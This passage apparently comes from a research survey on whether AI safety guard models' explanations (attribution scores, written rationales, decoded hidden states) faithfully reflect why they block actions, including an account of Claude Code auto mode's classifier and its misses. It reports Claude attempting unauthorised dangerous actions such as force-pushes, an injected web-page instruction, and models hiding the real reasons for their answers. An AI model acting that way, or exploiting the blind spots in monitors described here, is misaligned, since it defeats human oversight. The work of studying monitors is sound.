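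The scores may not describe the agent that acted. In their case studies, Liu and colleagues calculated the probabilities with AgentDoG, so the scores show what would have led AgentDoG to produce the action. In one case, a user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, and the contact list contained three people with that name. The agent guessed that the user meant a coworker. AgentDoG gave the step with this guess a score of 0.40, but the model it was trained from gave the same step −0.26. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training improved the diagnosis. AgentDoG's answer is more plausible, but it would be faithful only if it matched what led the agent to act.

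Qian and colleagues used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to run the agent and to score its sessions. They tested the method on eight sessions in which five people had marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have caused the action. About 94% of the time, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for simple removal. The test is small, and it measures agreement with what people found plausible.

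### Training a guard to mark the words

Another approach is to train the guard to produce the explanation along with the verdict. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) do this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with LEG, a small model that checks the prompts people send to a language model. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. One classifier uses a weighted average of these lists to decide whether the prompt is safe, and another uses each word's list to decide whether to mark that word as unsafe.

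The second classifier needed examples of correctly marked words, which existing datasets lacked. Islam and Surdeanu got them from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model. They asked it about each prompt twice, once why the prompt was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe, and requested a list of the relevant words each time. Because one of these questions is always misleading and a language model may accept its premise, they kept only the words that appeared in both lists, and only if GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict both times.

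One prompt asks how to hack into an account and steal personal data. GPT-4o-mini classified it as unsafe both times. Its first list contained "hack into" and "steal personal data", and its second contained "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The overlap, "hack" and "steal personal data", became the training labels. This produced labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two datasets and 86% in a third. For the remaining prompts, LEG was trained only on the verdict.

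GPT-4o-mini selected these words without access to LEG, using its own criteria for an unsafe prompt, and LEG was trained to reproduce the selections. LEG's design allows it to mark a word that had almost no weight in the average behind its verdict. Islam and Surdeanu found that hiding the marked words often changed the verdict, which is some evidence of faithfulness, though deletion has problems as a test.

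They also compared LEG's marked words with those chosen by SHAP and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the guard's responses to many altered copies of a prompt. On one dataset, the largest LEG model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for SHAP and 0.32 for LIME. But the correct answers were GPT-4o-mini's labels, which LEG had learned to imitate. SHAP and LIME were explaining a different classifier, whose verdicts may have depended on other words. LEG's higher score therefore shows that it predicts GPT-4o-mini's choices well, but is little evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

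GPT-4o-mini's choices are at least reasonable, since a human expert who marked 50 prompts from each dataset agreed with them moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.44 and 0.55. Many disagreements were about where a phrase ended, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

LEG's main advantage is its speed. The largest version takes about 15 milliseconds to give a verdict and mark the words, while the LIME explanations required 1,500 altered copies of each prompt. A company could run LEG on every message and use slower methods only when someone disputes a block.

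### When the methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and get conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, 21 of whom had often met such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

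Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position. This matters for guard models, which also read text. The methods agreed more on data with few inputs, and on images LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both divided the picture into the same regions.

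Some of this disagreement arises because the methods have different purposes. In case B, the file scores 0 under removal and 0.425 under Shapley values, and both calculations are correct. Krishna and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tabular data. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with another method that accounts for an input's distance from zero. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

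People who use the methods don't seem to choose between them on this basis. Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them. In 86% of the answers, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) addresses the disagreement by training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree about it, but takes no position on whether the explanations are right. A guard model trained this way would confuse its operators less, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. In cases A and B, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree exactly, but neither shows the employee whether one change would be enough.

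### What the shares cannot tell anyone

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this last problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if it treats each input's effect separately when the model just adds those effects up.

Suppose an agent proposes a $1,000 refund, and only the amount affects the guard's score. The guard gives this refund 0.90 and the baseline, a $0 refund, 0.05. A complete attribution method, meaning one whose attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, must attribute 0.85 to the amount. It must do so whether the guard's score reaches 0.90 at $100 and stays there, or stays at 0.05 until $950 and then climbs. Yet a guard with the first pattern would block a $900 refund, while a guard with the second would allow it.

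The theorem applies to someone who sees only an input's share and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the real input, such as whether the score rises or falls with the amount. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no method of using the share is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is because changing the model's behaviour further from the real input, towards the baseline, can produce any share without affecting its behaviour nearby.

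The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks, which are flexible enough, but not to linear models. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly detect whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. The theorem describes the worst case, so a guard trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were still close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

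One response is to give credit to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own share can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but it also shows that giving shares to groups can work. In case B, a report that treated the file and the address as a group could correctly state that changing both would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.05. Someone still has to find the right groups among the many possible ones in a long email.

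Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This suits blocked actions because the employee's question is usually specific and the company can rerun its own guard. At 15 milliseconds a run, a guard as fast as LEG could score a thousand versions of an email in 15 seconds. The engineer has to use the version of the guard that blocked the email and choose changes that the employee could make.

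## When a language model gives the reason for a block, did that reason decide it?

Some guard models explain a block in words instead of scores. For the office email, such a guard might write, "The agent is sending a confidential customer file to an address the user never mentioned." An employee will probably find this easier to use than a list of shares. But the guard may have blocked the email for some other reason, and a different model may even have written the sentence. The point at which a model writes a rationale also affects what a reader can infer from it.

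### Before the verdict, after it, or on request

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A rationale-first guard writes its rationale before its verdict, so the rationale can affect the verdict. But the guard still has access to the email and may base its verdict on that alone, in which case it would have given the same verdict after any rationale.

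A verdict-first guard writes its verdict before its rationale, so the rationale cannot have affected the verdict. The rationale may still be accurate, because the features of the email that led to the block may also shape the rationale. But the guard is continuing a text that already contains the word "unsafe", and it might have defended "safe" equally well if that had been the verdict.

In other systems, a separate module writes the rationale only when somebody asks for it, so its text is always post hoc. Some of these modules can read the guard's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. These states helped produce the verdict, so the module has some access to the real reasons. Whether its text reports them depends on what its developers trained it to write.

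Writing a rationale before every verdict takes a long time, so developers have a practical reason to avoid it. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared guards of all three designs, each with about eight billion parameters.

| Design | Guard | Time to reach a verdict | Extra time for a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale first | GuardReasoner | 792 ms | None |
| Verdict first | ThinkGuard | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
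| Separate module | REALGUARD | 57 ms | 245 ms |

They also trained GuardReasoner models of three sizes further in two ways. Some continued to write rationales first, and others learned to give only the verdict. The average F1 scores with and without rationales were 82.0 and 81.5 for the smallest model, 82.8 and 83.0 for the middle one, and 83.6 and 83.0 for the largest. This suggests that a guard can reach most of these verdicts without writing a rationale first. However, all the models had learned from rationales earlier, which may have helped them. Some individual verdicts could also have depended on the rationale even though the averages were similar.

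### What models leave out of their reasoning

The best-known evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit the real reason for its answer comes from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts that nudged the models towards a wrong answer, either through worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A or through a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models often followed the nudge. Accuracy fell most, by about 36 percentage points, when the user suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5 and the prompt had no worked examples. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the nudge.

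Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

A model's written reasoning does sometimes affect its answer. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek and colleagues trained models to forget individual steps of their reasoning, and this often changed the answer. Even so, a reader can't assume that the written reasoning is complete.

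These experiments used exam-style questions, but a guard's explanation can leave out the reason for a block in the same way. If the guard's training data contained many malicious emails to free webmail addresses, it might block the office email because of the recipient's domain but give the customer file as the reason.

### When the verdict contradicts the rationale

A contradiction between a rationale and its verdict is easier to spot than an omission. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in rationale-first guards and called the problem the deliberation-to-enforcement gap. In under-enforcement, the guard identifies a danger in its rationale but gives a verdict of safe. For example, it might write that the office email would expose a customer's data and then let the email through. In over-enforcement, the guard describes something harmless in its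 rationale but blocks it anyway.

Either contradiction is good evidence that the verdict did not come from the rationale. Agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that it did, because a guard could block an action based on the webmail domain alone and still write a rationale that supports the block.

Wang, Chu and colleagues measure the gap with two scores on a ten-point scale. The policy-grounding score rates how well the rationale applies a written safety policy, which covers 25 categories of risk, including personal privacy and commercial secrets. The decision-entailment score rates how well the verdict follows from the rationale. A weighted average gives the overall consistency score:

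```
consistency  =  λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment
```

A language model judge assigns both scores. Under its instructions for entailment, the lowest marks, 1 to 3, are for a rationale and verdict that flatly contradict each other. But the judge must also deduct points if the rationale misses a type of harm or ignores the context, which are faults in the rationale itself. A guard can therefore lose marks for entailment even when its verdict follows from its rationale. Wang, Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that more checking by people would help.

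They then trained a guard, ConsisGuard, to close the gap. In one part of the training, called policy-to-decision trajectory distillation, DeepSeek-R1 receives the policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale. The judge scores the result, and the guard learns only from examples that score above a threshold. Because DeepSeek-R1 has the verdict before it starts writing, its rationales justify a verdict it was given, and the guard learns to produce that kind of text before giving its own verdict.

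The other part, functional coupling alignment, works on the inside of the network. The researchers trace which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, matter most for writing the rationale and which matter most for the verdict. The two groups are partly different. Adding up the average activity in each group gives one vector for the rationale, *v*(R), and one for the verdict, *v*(Y). Examples with high consistency scores supply reference vectors, marked here with a star, and the training reduces this quantity:

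```
|v(R) − v*(R)|²  +  |v(Y) − v*(Y)|²
   +  η |(v(Y) − v(R)) − (v*(Y) − v*(R))|²
```

The last term keeps the difference between the two vectors close to what it was in the consistent examples. This may strengthen the link between rationale and verdict. But a guard could match these averages without its verdict depending on what the rationale says about a particular email.

The table shows how a seven-billion-parameter model performed when the researchers left out each part of its training. The F1 scores are averages over five benchmarks of users' prompts and five of models' responses.

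| Version | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Without distillation | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
| Without coupling alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

Removing distillation reduces accuracy the most, lowering F1 by 5.7 points on prompts and 3.8 on responses. Dropping either score used to filter the examples lowers F1 by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Coupling alignment adds less than one point of F1 and raises consistency by about 0.3, or about 0.6 in a smaller, three-billion-parameter model. The 0.3 gain is hard to interpret because the same base model scored 8.02 for consistency on prompts in this comparison and 8.39 in another.

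That other comparison included direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. This method scored higher on consistency than ConsisGuard, 9.65 against 9.36 on prompts and 9.71 against 9.42 on responses, but had a slightly lower F1. Wang, Chu and colleagues argue that such methods can improve surface consistency but do less for the internal link between rationale and verdict. If they are right, a guard can score high on consistency while that link remains weak, so the score is a poor guide to faithfulness.

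### Rationales recovered from hidden states

REALGUARD reasons without writing text, by feeding its own hidden state back in as the next input up to six times before giving its verdicts. Its developers started with guards that reasoned in words and replaced the words with hidden states in three stages. When someone wants an explanation, a separate model called the audit decoder writes one from the conversation and the hidden states. Training the decoder never changes the guard.

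Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose language model, rated 86% of the decoder's explanations acceptable for the middle-sized guard and 88% for the largest. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with its ratings in about 95% of cases. An acceptable explanation had to fit the conversation and give enough support for a judgement about it. This tests plausibility, so an explanation could pass without reporting anything about the guard.

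Liu, Li and colleagues also trained a decoder that received the conversation but not the guard's hidden states, and Qwen3.5-27B still accepted 84% of its explanations. That decoder could only infer the guard's reason from the conversation. When a decoder had the hidden states but not the conversation, the acceptance rate was only 38% for the middle-sized guard and 59% for the largest. The hidden states do add something, but a decoder can write most of the acceptable explanations without them.

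The decoder can also write a convincing reason for a wrong verdict. In one example, a user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin, and an AI assistant answered that it is not, although an overdose can kill. REALGUARD classified the answer as harmless, and the decoder's explanation was that it "provides factual information without any negative implications". An auditor can't tell from this whether the guard treated a false claim as true, failed to recognise the misspelled name or didn't account for dose. Liu, Li and colleagues write that the usefulness of such explanations "does not establish causal faithfulness".

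*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a similar guard, LR-GUARD. It learns from ARBITER, a guard that writes three texts before giving its verdict: the strongest innocent interpretation of a prompt, the strongest harmful one, and a comparison of the two. LR-GUARD replaces these texts with 32 special tokens and computes their hidden states in a single pass. It takes about half a second per prompt, compared with nearly ten seconds for ARBITER. A reconstruction module can write out the three texts from the hidden states on request. Unlike REALGUARD's decoder, this module trains together with the guard and influences what the hidden states contain.

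The reconstructed texts closely resemble the ones ARBITER wrote, with an average similarity in meaning between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1. But ARBITER did not make LR-GUARD's decisions. The similarity shows that the module predicts well what ARBITER would write about a prompt, and the module receives the prompt as well as the hidden states.

One person also compared the texts for 100 prompts. In 72 cases, all three kept the meaning of ARBITER's versions. In 15 cases, the conclusion of the reconstructed comparison differed from LR-GUARD's verdict, so an auditor who asked for the reasoning would receive an argument for a decision the guard did not make.

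Islam and colleagues tested separately whether the hidden states affect the verdict. They replaced the hidden states for one prompt with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. When the two prompts had opposite labels, LR-GUARD generally became less confident in the right verdict. The hidden states therefore influence the decision, which is more than most studies of rationales establish.

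The test doesn't show that the reconstructed texts describe that influence. When the other prompt had the same label, LR-GUARD became more confident on average. Reasoning about a different prompt shouldn't help, so the hidden states may mostly carry a general signal of "safe" or "unsafe" rather than reasoning about one particular prompt. The researchers also replaced the states for all three stages at once, so the result can't show whether the states meant to hold an innocent interpretation actually do.

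### Right verdicts with false descriptions

A rationale can misdescribe the content even when the verdict is right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied guards that decide whether an image with text, such as a meme, is harmful. They split each rationale into small claims about the image, and a model checked whether the image supported each one. When a seven-billion-parameter model simply wrote a rationale and then a verdict, the image supported 73% to 81% of its claims on average, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on all four datasets.

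More accurate verdicts did not reliably come with more accurate descriptions. On one dataset, a method with extra reasoning steps raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6% but lowered the share of supported claims from 69% to 59%. Guards that could crop or enlarge the image were not consistently better either. In one such system, the seven-billion-parameter model used its image tools on only 21% to 28% of examples, and its crops often covered nearly the whole image.

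Wang, Zhao and colleagues then looked only at rationales whose claims about the image were all correct. Some were still wrong about what made the content harmful. For example, some guards correctly classified a meme as harmful but named the wrong group as its target. A measure of verdict accuracy alone would count such a case as a success.

The researchers reduced the false descriptions by changing the reward during training. The guard earned a bonus for using image tools only if its rationale was more accurate than one written without them. The share of supported claims rose to between 94.5% and 97.8%. Some of this gain may come from the guard learning what the automatic checker accepts, because the same checking procedure produced both the reward and the final score. The score for identifying the right harm improved much less on some datasets, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 10.1 points.

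These scores compare a rationale with the image and the dataset's labels, not with what produced the verdict. If a guard blocks an image because it mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, "the man is holding a rifle" describes the image wrongly but is faithful to the decision. Correcting that sentence afterwards would make the rationale more accurate but less faithful. A guard could also describe the image correctly but base its decision on something it never mentioned.

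### Auto mode's two passes

Claude Code's auto mode decides whether to block actions in everyday use, and it writes reasoning for only some of those decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), a classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the classifier flags it, in which case the classifier examines the same material again and reasons in writing before giving a final verdict. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) still describes auto mode as a set of built-in rules and a two-stage classifier.

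Auto mode is therefore rationale-first for the actions its classifier blocks. The written reasoning may explain why the second pass upheld a block, but it doesn't explain why the first pass flagged the action. If the first pass lets an action through, there is no reasoning to examine.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while both passes together blocked 0.4%. The second pass reversed about 95% of the first pass's false alarms. The written reasoning may not have decided many of these cases, because the second pass also drops the instruction to block if in doubt, and that change might have reversed them by itself.

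The second pass also lets through some dangerous actions that the first pass caught. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to take a dangerous action that went beyond what the user had authorised. The first pass missed 6.6% of them, and the two passes together missed 17%. On these figures, more than a third of the missed actions got past the first pass and left no reasoning.

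In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and Claude might then attempt a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as dangerous but treats the cleanup request as permission for it.

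In a case like this, the verdict follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning contains a mistaken step about consent. The case resembles under-enforcement because the reasoning identifies a danger and the action still goes ahead. A check for contradictions between the reasoning and the verdict could easily miss the mistake. To find it, someone would have to compare the reasoning with what the user wrote and with the policy on what counts as permission.

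The reasoning at least gave Anthropic a specific step to investigate, which a bare "no" would not have done. It is less certain that this step caused the misses. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

More recent figures measure how often auto mode reaches the right verdict, rather than why. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Neither result replaces the 17%, which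 concerned dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real sessions.

A reader who knows what information the classifier received can rule out some rationales. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. If this classifier had blocked the office email, it could have done so because the user never asked to send the file to that address, but not because of the malicious instruction on the web page, which it never received. A separate check scans such pages, but it only adds a warning for the agent.

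The reader also needs to know which version of the rules applied. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, whatever the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. If the office email fell into that category, the rationale "the user did not ask for this" would be true, but the classifier should have blocked the email even if the user had asked.

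## How can an explanation be tested for faithfulness?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to change the email, the rationale or the guard and check whether the verdict or the explanation changes as it should, because reading the explanation isn't enough to tell. Several tests do this, but each sometimes passes an unfaithful explanation or fails a faithful one.

### Deleting the marked words, or keeping only them

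Suppose a guard gives the office email a block probability of 0.92 and marks a few words as its reasons. An engineer deletes those words and reruns the guard, and the probability falls to 0.30. When the engineer gives the guard only the marked words, the probability is 0.85.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use these two checks as scores. Let *m* be the probability of the original verdict, *x* the full text and *r* the marked words:

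```
comprehensiveness  =  m(x) − m(x without r)  =  0.92 − 0.30  =  0.62
sufficiency        =  m(x) − m(r alone)      =  0.92 − 0.85  =  0.07
```

High comprehensiveness suggests that the guard relied on the marked words. A sufficiency score near zero suggests that those words were almost enough by themselves, so, unlike with comprehensiveness, a lower score is better. If comprehensiveness is negative, the guard became more confident when the marked words were removed.

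Some methods score every word instead of marking a few, so the engineer has to decide how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

They also score randomly chosen words for comparison. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, random words had an average sufficiency of 0.005, which looks almost perfect. On movie reviews, random words had 0.330 and LIME's choices 0.093. A score of 0.07 would therefore be no better than chance for the Wikipedia questions but very good for the reviews. The engineer can't tell much from either of the office email's scores without also testing the same number of random words.

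### ARBITER's explanation phrases

ARBITER, the guard whose reasoning LR-GUARD learned to compress, also lists the exact phrases that make a prompt unsafe. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested whether ARBITER's verdicts depend on these phrases by deleting them. They trained three versions of ARBITER, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. For every harmful prompt that ARBITER had classified as unsafe, they deleted the first listed phrase, then the first two, the first three and finally all of them, rerunning the guard each time.

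The table shows the average probability of "unsafe" when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Full prompt | Without the first phrase | Without any listed phrase | Comprehensiveness, all phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.99 | 0.542 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.877 | 0.561 | 0.439 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.642 | 0.428 | 0.572 |

Comprehensiveness for all phrases ranged from 0.439 to 0.808 across the nine combinations of training and test data. The AOPC, which here is the average over the four deletion settings, ranged from 0.296 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.531.

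These large drops are good evidence that ARBITER's verdicts depend on the phrases taken together. It is less clear that the phrases matter more than other words, because the researchers report no random deletions. They also report no sufficiency scores. Deleting "steal personal data" from a request makes the request less harmful, so any competent guard should become less confident. Deleting phrases listed by someone who had never seen ARBITER might therefore lower its confidence just as much.

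On WildGuardMix, the average probability was still 0.561 with all the phrases removed, so the remaining text was enough to block at least some prompts. The test also covers only correct blocks. An employee who disputes a block usually thinks it was a false alarm, and the results don't show whether ARBITER's phrases are faithful for false alarms.

### Overlapping causes and broken sentences

Deletion can miss overlapping causes, as in case B of the earlier example, where either a confidential file or an outside recipient was enough for a score of 0.90. Suppose an explanation names only the file. Replacing the file with a public one leaves the score at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the explanation looks unfaithful. But keeping the confidential file and removing the outside recipient also leaves the score at 0.90, so sufficiency is 0, which is a perfect result.

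In case A, where the guard reacted mainly to the combination, the same explanation gets 0.75 for both scores, which is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency. With both scores, an engineer can tell the two cases apart, which was not possible with Shapley values.

Overlap may also explain some of ARBITER's results. On WildGuardMix, deleting the first phrase lowered the probability by 0.123, while deleting all the phrases lowered it by 0.439. The other phrases may have kept the probability high after the first was deleted, or the first may have mattered less than the others.

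Deletion also produces text that no one would write. Without its marked words, the office email might read "Please send the to". The guard's training data probably contained few such sentences, so its score may partly reflect the broken grammar. This is a bigger problem when testing sufficiency, because the guard receives only a few words. If it gives a high score to any odd fragment, almost any explanation will look sufficient. The comparison with random words would reveal this.

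In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied what sufficiency scores mean, using four small language models and six datasets in which people had marked words. If a low score means that the marked words are highly informative, models should do well on texts with low scores. The researchers found no such pattern, and some models tended to make more correct predictions on texts with the highest scores than on those with the lowest.

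Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score measures the effect of the surrounding text, not the strength of the marked words, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact". In one example, a model was more confident that a film review was positive when it saw only "the greatest family-oriented" than when it saw the whole sentence. The office email's score of 0.07 might mean that the rest of the email hardly mattered. Or the rest might contain a suspicious passage and a reassuring one that nearly cancel out, in which case the marked words leave out two passages that affected the guard.

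### Editing a written rationale

If a guard writes its rationale before its verdict, an engineer can edit the rationale and ask for the verdict again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with a large language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cutting the reasoning off after each sentence to see whether the model would already give the same answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly elementary science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

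The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer depended on the reasoning.

If editing the rationale doesn't change the verdict, the rationale probably did not decide the case, but it may still be true. Even when an edit changes the verdict, the rationale may omit other reasons. Lanham and colleagues treat each test as ruling out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. They also reworded the reasoning to check whether the model was using something in the phrasing that a human reader would miss, and performance stayed about the same.

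*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) applies a different test to a guard that reasons before its verdict. When the guard wrote new rationales for the same input, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's hidden state at the end of its reasoning. The classifier gave much the same verdict when applied to hidden states from early in the reasoning. Na concludes that the guard's verdict is effectively settled before it reasons.

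The hidden-state result supports this better than the new rationales do. A guard that writes several rationales for the same email will probably make much the same argument each time, so the verdict would stay the same even if it depended entirely on the argument. A stronger test would give the guard a rationale for the opposite verdict.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a precise version of this test for models that write down intermediate findings from which a fixed rule gives the decision. It first checks whether the model's decision matches its findings, then edits the findings and checks again. Suppose a guard writes "recipient: outside; file: confidential; confirmed by user: no" and blocks the email. The engineer changes "outside" to "inside", which should allow the email under the company's rule. If the guard still blocks it, its decision doesn't depend on that finding, even though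 the two matched before the edit.

An engineer can learn more from contradictions between an explanation and a verdict than from the consistency that Wang and colleagues scored for ConsisGuard. Two people compared ARBITER's written deliberation with its verdict for 200 prompts and found that the deliberation agreed with the verdict in only about 85% of cases. In the other 15% or so, the deliberation can't be a faithful account of the verdict, though some deliberations may have been cut short because the researchers limited their length. ARBITER also names a winning interpretation just before its verdict, and this matched the verdict 99.5% of the time.

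An engineer can also edit the input and see whether the rationale mentions the change. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that some edits substantially changed models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasons. An omission isn't necessarily an attempt to hide something, since a changed number may be easier for a model to name than a change in how a passage is written.

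### Predicting verdicts on other cases

An accurate explanation of why the guard blocked one email should help someone predict what it will do with similar emails. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A second language model, the predictor, receives a question, the first model's answer and a slightly altered version of the question. It predicts the first model's answer to the altered version, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

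```
gain  =  (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
         / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If a predictor gets 70% of a guard's verdicts right without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The questions in each pair differed in at most two details. The gain from the models' explanations ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

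However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, and the models' ordinary explanations didn't help predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made specific claims that were often wrong. A guard that checks refund requests with a few fixed fields may be closer to Mayne and colleagues' questions, but the office email is closer to these open-ended prompts, so the good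 results may not carry over to it.

Predictors can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, the models still predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always chose the correct class would have scored 50%. The models must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

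A predictor might similarly see that an email looks dangerous and guess that a guard will block it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1", but Poché and colleagues found that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. An explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", beat every real method they tested. They recommend including more of the classifier's errors, where guessing the right answer doesn't help, and always comparing explanations with one that only names the predicted class.

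Even a real gain doesn't prove faithfulness, as Rudin's objection to imitation models implies.

### Randomising the guard's weights

Some attribution methods produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. The test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the highlighting should change.

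Plain gradients changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, barely did. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers. The parts that counted for and against the answer had changed completely, but someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed this.

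In another test, the researchers trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It could memorise them but not learn any real connection between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

A company could run the same check on a guard. If a method highlights "confidential" and "password" whether the guard's weights are trained or random, it is probably just picking out words that look important. But a method that passes may still be wrong. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) points out that a change in the explanation doesn't guarantee that the original was correct.

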